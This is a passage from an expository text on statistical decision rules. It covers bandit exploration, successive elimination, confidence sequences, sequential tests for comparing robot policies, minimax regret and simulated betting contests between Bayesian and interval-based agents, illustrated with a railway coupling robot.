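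This is the same choice as under Γ-maximax, repeated after every result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on choosing repeatedly between actions with unknown rewards, explains that an upper end can be high because the action has done well or because the agent has hardly tried it. Both are good reasons to run the action.

After one success in two tries, New's upper end is 0.987 and Old's is 0.531, so the robot runs New. If New then fails six times in a row, it has one success in eight tries and its upper end is 0.527, so the robot goes back to Old. The intervals still overlap, so interval estimation can stop running an action before another one dominates it.

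The robot may come back to New later. Old's interval narrows as the robot keeps running it, and after about 360 more runs at the usual success rate, Old's upper end falls below New's, which is 0.527. The robot then tries New once more. If that try succeeds, New's upper end rises to 0.60 and the robot continues with it. If it fails, New's upper end falls to 0.482, and the robot won't run New again unless Old's results get worse.

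So interval estimation can still stop trying a good program after bad luck. A smaller α reduces this risk by widening the intervals. The textbook's version, UCB1, sets the upper end by adding √(2 ln T / n) to the observed rate, where T is the total number of runs planned and n is the number of times the program has been tried. With T = 1,000 and one success in nine tries, New's upper end would be 1.35, far above Old's 0.62. At that success rate, the robot would give New about 54 tries before going back to Old, so UCB1 protects well against bad luck but takes many tries to reject a program that nearly always fails.

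In *The many faces of optimism*, Szita and Lőrincz (2018) compare several exploration methods on a simulated task with six slot machines. Over 5,000 steps, an agent that used confidence intervals collected an average reward of 9.2 million. An agent that ignored its results for an action until it had tried it many times collected 2.8 million. Their own method, which starts with optimistic estimates and updates them after every try, collected the most, at 10.0 million.

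### Successive elimination

Interval estimation tries to collect successes while it learns, and it never declares a winner. Successive elimination is a better fit if the aim is to find the best action. It combines interval dominance with a schedule of trials:

1. Run every remaining action once.
2. Recompute their intervals.
3. Drop every action that another one beats.
4. Repeat until only one action is left.

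In *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit*, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) proved bounds on how many trials this takes and how often it picks the wrong action. Their version tries all the remaining actions equally often, so their intervals are equally wide. The algorithm can drop an action as soon as its observed rate is one full interval width below the best one.

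The table compares Old with New for several possible records of New, using exact 95% intervals. Old's interval stays at about 0.469 to 0.531 because a few more runs hardly change it.

| New's record | New's interval | Interval estimation runs | Successive elimination runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.013 to 0.987 | New | both |
| 1 of 5 | 0.005 to 0.716 | New | both |
| 1 of 8 | 0.003 to 0.527 | Old | both |
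| 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.445 | Old | Old only |
| 9 of 10 | 0.555 to 0.997 | New | New only |

With more than two actions, successive elimination saves trials by dropping the worst actions early. Suppose three new programs succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of trials. The third typically drops out after about 96 rounds and the second after about 384, which makes 864 trials in all. Running all three programs for 384 rounds would take 1,152.

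### How many trials separation takes

These numbers follow from the width of the intervals. For a success probability near one half, each arm of a 95% interval is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 0.98/√n. If both programs have n tries and their observed rates differ by the true gap, Δ, the intervals separate when two arms fit into the gap:

Δ = 2 × 0.98/√n, so n = 3.84/Δ².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of tries. The robot also loses Δ couplings on average each time it runs the worse program.

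| Gap | Tries of each program | Couplings lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 384 | 38 |
| 0.02 | 9,600 | 192 |

With this many tries, there is only an even chance that the intervals will separate in a single comparison. For an 80% chance, the robot needs about 1.7 times as many tries.

If the two programs are equally good, a sound version of successive elimination will probably never end. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore let the user set a tolerance, ε. The algorithm stops once it has tried each remaining action often enough and returns the one with the best record. With high probability, that action is at most ε worse than the best action.

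Suppose the programmer will accept a program up to ten percentage points worse than the best. On the normal approximation, the robot can run each program 135 times and choose the one with the higher success rate. Its chance of picking a program more than ten points worse is at most 5%. A tolerance of five points requires about 540 runs of each program. A general bound in Even-Dar and colleagues' proof, which does not rely on the normal approximation, requires about 880 runs of each program for a tolerance of ten points.

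This is a much better way to end a near-tie than waiting for the intervals to separate. If the gap is 0.02, the robot would need thousands of tries to find out which program is better, and using the better one would gain it only two more couplings in every hundred tries.

### Why repeated checking causes errors

Successive elimination compares the intervals after every round, but an ordinary 95% interval keeps its coverage only if the results do not determine when the robot stops. In an example from the textbook on bandits, an agent tries an action twice, then a third time only if both tries failed. If the true success probability is 0.5, the average observed rate at the end is 0.54, because the agent gets another chance to succeed only after a bad start.

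Repeated comparisons also make the intervals more likely to separate by chance. Suppose two programs are equally good, and the robot compares their 95% intervals after each of several equal-sized batches of tries. The table shows the probability that it names a winner at least once, under the normal approximation.

| Comparisons | Robot knows Old's success probability | Equal numbers of tries for both programs |
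|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 19% | 3% |
| 20 | 25% | 4% |
| 100 | 37% | 6% |

The right-hand column starts low because separate intervals are a strict requirement, so the error rate reaches 5% only after about forty comparisons. The left-hand column is closer to the robot's situation when it has 1,000 runs of Old and only a few of New. Without a limit on the number of comparisons, the probability approaches 100% in both columns.

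Direct tests have the same problem. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of equally good programs and applied Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, after every trial. The rate of false verdicts rose above the intended 5%. Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests again guaranteed a rate of at most 5%, but the test then missed many real differences.

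### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of tries. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval in the series contains the true value. This guarantee is stronger than that of ordinary intervals, and it allows the robot to check the results after any number of tries and stop at any point.

One simple way to construct such a sequence is to divide α among all possible numbers of tries. For y successes in t tries, this gives

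y/t ± √(ln(4t²/α) / (2t)).

The probability that the interval misses the true value at any particular t is at most α/(2t²). These probabilities add up to less than α, however long the robot continues. If both programs have such a sequence of intervals, the risk of ever naming the worse one is also below α.

Even-Dar and colleagues use the same construction, but the radius they print is about 1.4 times as wide as their proof requires. *Learning Optimal Decision Making for an Industrial Truck Unloading Robot* (2021), which applies successive elimination to a robot's choice of actions, uses twice the radius this formula gives. When each try is recorded only as a success or failure, doubling the radius roughly quadruples the number of tries.

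Even the narrower version requires many tries. After 100 tries with α = 0.05, it extends 0.26 to either side of the observed rate, compared with about 0.10 for an ordinary interval. To separate two programs, the robot needs about 900 tries of each for a gap of 0.2, 4,200 for a gap of 0.1 and 140,000 for a gap of 0.02. Much of this requirement comes from the simple construction and from comparing separate intervals, so sequential tests designed for comparing two programs need far fewer tries.

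### Comparing two robot policies

Robotics researchers often have to decide which of two control policies is better from only 10 to 60 trials of each. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed a test called STEP for this purpose. The user sets the permitted error and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, a precomputed table shows whether to name a winner or continue, given the two success counts. Each pair uses an equal share of the permitted error, which is 0.01 percentage points for a 5% limit and at most 500 pairs.

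The next table shows when STEP reached a decision. The third and fourth comparisons used a simulator, and the other four used real robots.

| Task | Success rates | Permitted error | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy at verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 5% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 5% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 1% | 500 | 131 |
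| Stacking cubes | 0% and 3% | 1% | 500 | 225 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 5% | 100 | none |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 5% | 100 | none |

In the towel task, the researchers had run 50 trials of each policy, 31 more than STEP needed to reach its verdict. STEP also needed slightly fewer trials than interval dominance would have, even though it allowed a check after every trial. At the same success rates, with 14 and 23 successes in 25 trials each, ordinary Wilson intervals have only just separated, with the lower one ending at 0.733 and the higher one starting at 0.750.

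The carrot comparisons show that 100 trials can reveal little about small differences. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if the observed success rates were the true ones, even an ideal test given those rates in advance would need about 500 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of reaching a verdict. The cube task took fewer trials, although its success rates differed by only three percentage points, because success rates close to zero vary much less by chance.

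STEP requires a maximum number of trials and handles only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a more flexible test, N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the test multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and the old policy, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier trials. The test declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

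With a stake of 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. If both succeed or both fail, the evidence stays the same. A verdict takes eight pairs in favour of the new policy if there are none against it, and ten if there is one against.

If the new policy is no better, these bets do not make money on average, so someone who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the test continues. The paper's theorem is instead worded as a bound on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The proof does not support that reading, because it bounds only the probability that the test declares the new policy better when it is not.

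Snyder and colleagues compared the tests on simulated success-or-failure data, with up to 1,000 trials of each policy. STEP stopped after an average of 95 trials and N-SCORE after about 120. When the policies' success probabilities differed by ten percentage points, both tests identified the better policy in more than 95% of cases. STEP is faster because it uses nearly all of the permitted error, while N-SCORE leaves some unused so that testing can continue without a fixed end.

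They also applied the tests to existing results for five tasks on real robots, where the original researchers had run 500 trials in total. STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE 388. When N-SCORE used scores for partial progress instead of success or failure, it needed 286. In a simulator, the same change reduced the number of trials needed from 1,488 to 598, out of 2,000. The savings depend partly on how many trials the original researchers chose to run. Progress scores also measure something slightly different from success rates, since a policy can get further on average and still finish the task less often.

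### When the agent cannot experiment

Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the agent makes the same decision repeatedly under the same conditions. If the robot has only one coupling to do, it has no later choice that a trial could improve, so it needs a fallback rule unless someone can run the trials beforehand.

Experiments may also be too dangerous. Successive elimination keeps running a bad program until the evidence is clear, which is unacceptable if one failure can wreck a car. A simulator or a test track avoids the damage, but the results may not carry over to real work. The agent may have to rely on existing records instead. *Active & Passive Causal Inference* (Im and Cho, 2023) explains why this is harder than learning from an experiment that assigns actions at random. For example, if the operators used Old mostly for difficult cars, its record makes it look worse than it is.

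If conditions change, the robot must keep experimenting. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest letting old statistics fade in interval estimation. For example, the robot could multiply all its counts by 0.99 after every run. The record of a program it has stopped running then shrinks and its interval widens, so within about a hundred runs the robot tries it again. This keeps the robot from settling permanently on one program, but it also limits the record of any program, even one it runs every time, to the equivalent of 100 tries. If that program succeeds half the time, its interval stays at least as wide as 0.40 to 0.60, and the robot can rarely separate programs whose success probabilities differ by less than 20 percentage points.

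## How well the rule performs: expected loss and betting simulations

Interval dominance rarely picks the wrong program. But when the intervals overlap, the robot still has to run some program, and its default may be the worse one. An error rate that covers only the cases where the rule picks a program leaves these mistakes out. Statistical decision theory includes them by measuring how many couplings a rule loses on average compared with always running the better program.

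### Expected regret

The economist Charles Manski proposed this standard for choosing between treatments in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004). For two programs, a rule's expected regret is

P(the rule picks the worse program) × |p(New) − p(Old)|.

Suppose Old's true success rate is 50%, the same as its observed rate of 500 successes in 1,000 runs. The programmer tests New 100 times, and the robot then uses one program permanently. Interval dominance picks New if New has 63 or more successes and Old if New has 37 or fewer. If New has 38 to 62 successes, the robot runs its default. A simpler rule picks the program with the higher observed rate, so it picks New if New has 51 or more successes.

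| Rule | New succeeds 60% of the time: chance of picking New | Couplings lost per 100 later runs | New succeeds 40% of the time: chance of picking New | Couplings lost per 100 later runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance, Old as default | 31% | 6.9 | almost 0% | almost 0 |
| Interval dominance, New as default | almost 100% | almost 0 | 69% | 6.9 |
| Higher observed rate | 97% | 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.2 |

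Each default does perfectly in one case and badly in the other, while the higher-rate rule does well in both. Following the programmer's advice would lose fewer couplings than the higher-rate rule only if the programmer were right more than about 96% of the time, and in that case the 100 tests would hardly be needed.

These cases are also close to the worst for interval dominance. Whatever New's success probability, the rule loses at most about 7 couplings in 100 with either default. The higher-rate rule loses at most about one in 100, which happens when New is about four percentage points better than Old. Its loss is lower when the gap is smaller, because a mistake then loses few couplings, and when the gap is larger, because a mistake is then unlikely.

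Jörg Stoye, in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009), proved a more general result. If both actions have been tried equally often, no rule has a lower maximum regret than picking the action with the higher observed rate and tossing a coin for ties. In large samples this maximum is about 0.17 times the standard error of the difference, so about 145 tries of each program are enough to keep the expected loss below one coupling in 100, however close the programs are. Separating the intervals of two programs that differ by two percentage points takes about 9,600 tries of each.

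This does not contradict the earlier case against the higher-rate rule, under which a robot can abandon a good program after a single failure. That robot's mistake was to stop experimenting after one try. If it had to settle on a program after one try of New, the higher-rate rule would still be a reasonable choice. Its worst loss would be about 6 couplings in 100, when New succeeds 75% or 25% of the time. Interval dominance would always return the default, because one try can never separate New's interval from Old's. If Old were the default and New never failed, the robot would lose 50 couplings in 100.

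### Errors with unequal costs

One reply is that regret counts both kinds of mistake the same way, although adopting a bad new program may be worse than missing a good one. This reply can mean two things.

A failure may do more harm with one program than with the other. Suppose that a success is worth 1, a failure with Old is worth 0, and a failure with New damages the coupler and is worth −1. If New succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 2p − 1, which exceeds Old's 0.5 only if p is above 75%. The robot should therefore require a higher success rate from New, but it can do this without an interval, by comparing New's observed rate with 75% instead of 50%.

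Alternatively, wrongly adopting New may be worse than wrongly rejecting it, for example because the programmer cannot easily undo the switch. To find how much worse it would have to be to justify waiting for 63 successes, one can weight the losses from wrongly adopting New until the largest weighted loss equals the largest loss from wrongly rejecting it. On the normal approximation, the weight is about 1,800, compared with about 100 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Few designers who set α to 0.05 can have meant to treat one kind of mistake as 1,800 times as bad as the other. Manski similarly objects that the conventional error rates of significance tests in medicine are unrelated to the losses the errors cause.

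### A guarantee to go with the decision

Confidence intervals can still be useful to someone who has to answer for a decision. In *Certified Decisions* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Jiafeng Chen pair each recommended action with a certificate, an upper bound on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. A cautious user can adopt the recommendation only if the bound is low enough. One way to produce a recommendation and its certificate is to compute a confidence set, choose the action whose worst loss within the set is smallest, and report that worst loss as the bound. Andrews and Chen prove that nothing is lost by using only this method.

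This recipe's recommendation depends on the loss. If the loss is the failure rate, the recipe amounts to Γ-maximin, which adopts New if it succeeds in at least 57 of its 100 tests. The drawback of the guarantee is that if New succeeds 60% of the time, the robot adopts it with a probability of only 76%, compared with 97% under the higher-rate rule.

If the loss is regret, the robot gives up nothing to get the guarantee here. Minimax regret chooses the action whose interval has the higher midpoint, and New's Wilson interval has a higher midpoint than Old's exactly when New has 51 or more successes. If New has 60 successes, its interval runs from 0.502 to 0.691 and overlaps Old's, so interval dominance cannot choose between them. The robot can still choose New and certify that it is at most 0.531 − 0.502, or about three percentage points, worse than Old. This bound holds with about 90% confidence,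 because it relies on both 95% intervals. With 51 successes, the robot would still choose New, but the certified bound would be about 12 points.

Interval dominance gives a winner only when this bound falls to zero. That is a reasonable time to announce that one program is better, but a robot should start acting on the evidence sooner, since choosing New might give up three points when staying with Old might give up 22.

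### Kyburg and Teng's betting contest

Calculating regret requires a definite pair of success probabilities, whereas simulations can compare rules over many cases and as evidence accumulates. *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (Kyburg and Teng 2013, first presented in 1999) sets up a contest between an agent that uses confidence intervals and a Bayesian agent.

The players bet on a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. Before each toss, the simulation draws a random price t, between $0 and $1, for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. A player can buy a ticket, sell one or hold. The expected profit is p − t for buying, t − p for selling and zero for holding.

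- The Bayesian player starts with a prior for p, updates it after each toss, and buys if the price is at or below its current estimate. Otherwise it sells.
- The interval player computes a confidence interval for p. It buys if the price is at or below the lower end, sells if the price is at or above the upper end, and holds if the price is inside the interval.
- A third player treats the observed share of heads as the true probability and bets as the Bayesian does.

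The interval player uses interval dominance with holding as its default. Buying has an expected profit between L − t and U − t, so it beats holding when L is above t.

An agent that starts from complete ignorance has to hold at first, because its interval runs from 0 to 1. To avoid penalising it for this, Kyburg and Teng limited the number of bets. In the main comparison, each player could bet on half the tosses. The table gives the average profit in dollars per allowed bet, over coins that land heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The Bayesian has a flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, and the interval player uses 90% intervals.

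| Tosses | Observed-rate player | Bayesian player | Interval player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 0.304 | 0.315 | 0.289 |
| 20 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.393 |
| 50 | 0.329 | 0.330 | 0.444 |

The interval player earns almost nothing in the shortest games but overtakes the others between 10 and 20 tosses. By 50 tosses, it earns about a third more than they do.

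The confidence level had a moderate effect on the interval player's earnings. With 20 tosses and 10 allowed bets, the player earned between 0.408 and 0.413 per allowed bet at every level from 50% to 80%. It earned 0.393 at 90%, 0.370 at 95% and 0.321 at 99%, which is barely more than the Bayesian's 0.319. A higher confidence level widens the interval, so it contains more prices and the player bets less often. The Bayesian's average fell to 0.264 when its prior was equivalent to ten extra heads.

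Kyburg and Teng concluded that accepting and rejecting statistical hypotheses has practical advantages over purely probabilistic methods, and is more than a rough shorthand for them.

### Why the interval player won

That conclusion depends on a rule of the contest that made the Bayesian player bet on the last tosses of the game, whatever the price, while the interval player could choose which prices to bet at. Kyburg and Teng had the Bayesian player bet on the last tosses for simplicity, and so that it would bet when it had the most data.

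We can work out what the rule cost. A player who knew p exactly and bet at every price would earn |p − t| on average at price t. Over random prices, this comes to

(p² + (1 − p)²)/2,

which is 0.41 for a coin that lands heads 10% or 90% of the time, 0.29 for 30% or 70%, and 0.25 for a fair coin. The average over the five coins is 0.33. With 50 tosses, the Bayesian earned 0.330, so it had nothing left to gain from better estimates. The interval player's 0.444 is more than anyone could earn under the Bayesian's betting rule, even with perfect knowledge of the coin.

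The interval player therefore won by being selective about prices. A price far from p offers a large expected profit, and a price outside the confidence interval is usually far from p. But a Bayesian could also be selective by betting only when the price is far enough from its estimate. A player who knew each coin's bias and bet only at the more favourable half of the prices would earn about 0.52 per bet. Kyburg and Teng acknowledge that the comparison needs a more refined Bayesian strategy.

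Their own results show what happens as being selective becomes less valuable. The next table is for games of 20 tosses, and its last two columns give the profit per allowed bet times the number of bets.

| Allowed bets | Bayesian, per allowed bet | Interval player, per allowed bet | Bayesian, total | Interval player, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.534 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.480 | 1.95 | 2.88 |
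| 10 | 0.319 | 0.393 | 3.19 | 3.93 |
| 14 | 0.314 | 0.296 | 4.40 | 4.14 |
| 20 | 0.304 | 0.207 | 6.08 | 4.14 |

The advantage reverses between 10 and 14 allowed bets. The interval player's total stops growing at 14 because the player finds no more prices outside its interval and leaves the extra bets unused. When both players may bet on every toss, the Bayesian earns almost 50% more.

The railway robot's situation is closer to the last row, because whenever two cars need coupling it has to run one of the programs, even if the choice between Old and New is unclear.

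### A larger contest

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2021), in *A Battle in the Statistics Wars*, repeated the contest on a much larger scale. In each game, the players watched nine tosses and could bet on the tenth, or watched four and could bet on the fifth. They kept their observations across 1,000 games, and the sequence ran 1,000 times for each of five coins. All the players faced the same tosses and prices, and there was no limit on bets that would have rewarded waiting.

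The interval player used Clopper–Pearson intervals and chose by interval dominance, picking at random if several options remained undominated. The table shows average profits per game for a fair coin. A player with perfect knowledge would earn 0.25.

| Player | First 10 games of ten tosses | First 10 games of five tosses | First 1,000 games of five tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.251 | 0.238 | 0.249 |
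| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.249 |
| Interval dominance, 50% level | 0.244 | 0.228 | 0.249 |
| Interval dominance, 95% level | 0.222 | 0.195 | 0.248 |
| Interval dominance, 99% level | 0.209 | 0.169 | 0.247 |

The payoffs printed in the paper contain an error, since they would give every player an average profit of zero on a fair coin. The reported profits fit Kyburg and Teng's payoffs, so the error is probably only in the text.

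The cost of a high confidence level is easy to explain. When the price is inside the interval, the player's random choice among buying, selling and holding earns nothing on average, while a Bayesian still bets on the more likely side. If the interval has width w and is centred on the true probability, the average cost per game is about

w²/4.

An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore costs one cent per game. Over the first ten games of ten tosses, the formula predicts a cost of about three cents at the 95% level, which matches the gap in the table between the Bayesian and the 95% player. The cost is inversely proportional to the number of tosses, because the square of the width is, so all the players earn nearly the same in the long run.

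Radzvilas and colleagues found no systematic difference between the Bayesian and the interval player when the Bayesian had a flat prior and the interval player used a low confidence level. A strongly biased prior reduced profits far more than a high confidence level did. When the Bayesian started as if it had seen 99 extra heads, and the coin landed heads only 10% of the time, it lost 12 cents per game over the first ten games of five tosses. After 100 games, its average profit was only 0.28, compared with 0.41 for a flat prior.

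"No systematic difference" slightly overstates how well interval dominance performed. Over the first ten games, the 50% player earned less than the flat-prior Bayesian on all five coins, with both lengths of game. The average shortfall was 0.4 cents with ten tosses and one cent with five. Radzvilas and colleagues did not count differences of this size because they compared separate confidence intervals for the players' profits. They counted a player as falling short of the observed-rate benchmark only if the player's interval lay entirely below the benchmark's, which is the interval dominance rule applied to the players. Since all the players faced the same tosses and prices, a paired comparison would have been much more sensitive. The shortfall is small, but its sign and rough size match the formula's prediction.

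They also tried charging the interval player for holding, as Kyburg and Teng had suggested. The charge made it bet more often but had no reliable effect on its profit, probably because many of the extra bets were random.

Their explanation of the 1999 result is less convincing. They attribute the interval player's lead mainly to chance, because Kyburg and Teng ran only 100 games for each setting, though they mention that the player's freedom to hold may also have helped. But each average at 50 tosses covers up to 12,500 bets, so its standard error is only about half a cent, and the interval player led by 11 cents. The limit on bets explains the lead much better, and without that limit both studies find that the Bayesian does at least as well.

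### Other decision rules with the same intervals

A player with a confidence interval can also choose by rules other than interval dominance. In *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) compared nine decision rules, each at the 50%, 95% and 99% confidence levels. They kept the Clopper–Pearson intervals and the games of five tosses, and again used a Bayesian with a flat prior as the benchmark.

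The rules choose differently only when the price is inside the interval. The scores below are for the 95% level after 250 games, averaged over the five coins. A score of 100 means the player bet on heads and on tails as often as someone who knew the coin's bias would have.

| Rule | What the player did at a price inside the interval | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | bet according to its estimate | 99.8 |
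| Hurwicz, η = 0.25 or 0.5 | bet according to the interval's midpoint | 99.7 |
| E-admissibility | the same, in the simulation | 99.7 |
| Maximum entropy | bet according to the value in the interval nearest to one half | 97.6 |
| Interval dominance | chose at random among heads, tails and holding | 97.6 |
| Minimax regret | held in the middle third of the interval | 97.6 |
| Hurwicz, η = 0.75 | held in the middle half | 96.3 |
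| Ellsberg's mixture of average and worst case | held at most prices | 93.7 |
| Γ-maximin | always held | 92.4 |

Radzvilas and colleagues concluded that players who use confidence intervals can match the Bayesian, but only if they follow one of the three leading rules and set the confidence level at 50%. At the 95% and 99% levels, the Bayesian kept a small but statistically significant advantage on every coin except the fair one.

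Two of these scores were not produced by the rules as the paper defines them. When the price is inside the interval, betting on heads is best if p is at the upper end, betting on tails is best if p is at the lower end, and holding is tied for best if p equals the price. E-admissibility therefore keeps all three options, as interval dominance does, and a player that picks among them at random should have the same results under both rules. But the recorded E-admissibility player never chose at random. It made the same decisions as the Hurwicz player that bets according to the midpoint, so the code evidently used some other rule.

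The code also seems to have reversed the weights in Ellsberg's rule, which should rely more on the average case as the interval narrows. By the printed definition, a player using the rule should hold at a smaller share of the prices inside its interval as it plays more games. For a fair coin at the 95% level, that share instead rose from 82% over the first 250 games to 89% over the first 1,000.

Without these two, the rules that matched the Bayesian were those that compare the price with the midpoint of the interval. The midpoint is a single estimate pulled slightly towards one half, and so is the mean of a Bayesian distribution that started from a flat prior, so it is not surprising that the two lead to nearly the same bets. This shows that an agent can bet well with a confidence interval if it reduces the interval to one number, but it gives little support to rules that keep it as an interval.

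The scores should also be read with caution, because the scoring method counts how often a player bets on each side and ignores the prices. On a fair coin, a player could bet on heads whenever a ticket costs more than 50 cents and on tails whenever it costs less. It would bet on each side half the time and get a perfect score, while losing an average of 25 cents per game. The method also gives partial credit for random choices and little for holding, which is the only reason interval dominance scores higher than Γ-maximin. On the fair coin at the 95% level, both players bet on heads in about 111 of the first 250 games and on tails in about 111. In the remaining 27, interval dominance chose at random and Γ-maximin held, and both of these earn nothing on average. In the paper's graphs of actual profits, the two rules tie for last.

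Those 27 undecided games are 11% of the total. Over the next 750 games, the share falls below 4%. In this kind of problem, the choice of rule for overlapping intervals matters mainly at the beginning.

Radzvilas and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other problems. In their problem, even a small sample is worth acting on, each bet is small, and the coin never changes. They add that a 50% confidence level suits these bets but would be far too lax for publishing scientific findings. That level is the lowest Loui's method could reach at even stakes, but here it is fixed before seeing the data.

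### Free information

A more important difference from the railway robot is that the coin players see every toss, whether or not they bet on it. When they hold, they miss a chance of profit, but their intervals keep narrowing. In the simulations, interval dominance therefore recovers from its slow start within a few hundred games. A robot that falls back on Old gets no further evidence about New, so it may never recover.

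The same difference affects the case for using intervals at all. In *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, a talk on the 2023 study, De Pretis, Peden and Radzvilas (2024) describe a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.5 both before seeing any tosses and after seeing ten million, half of them heads. That probability does not show how much the Bayesian has learned, but the Bayesian's full distribution over the coin's possible biases does. De Pretis et al. suggest that representing ignorance more faithfully, with sets of probabilities, may make an agent's decisions worse.

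In the coin game, an agent does not need to measure its own ignorance, because it will see the next toss anyway and the value of a bet depends only on the estimate. For the robot, such a measure is useful because a wide interval for New is a good reason to run New next if many couplings remain.
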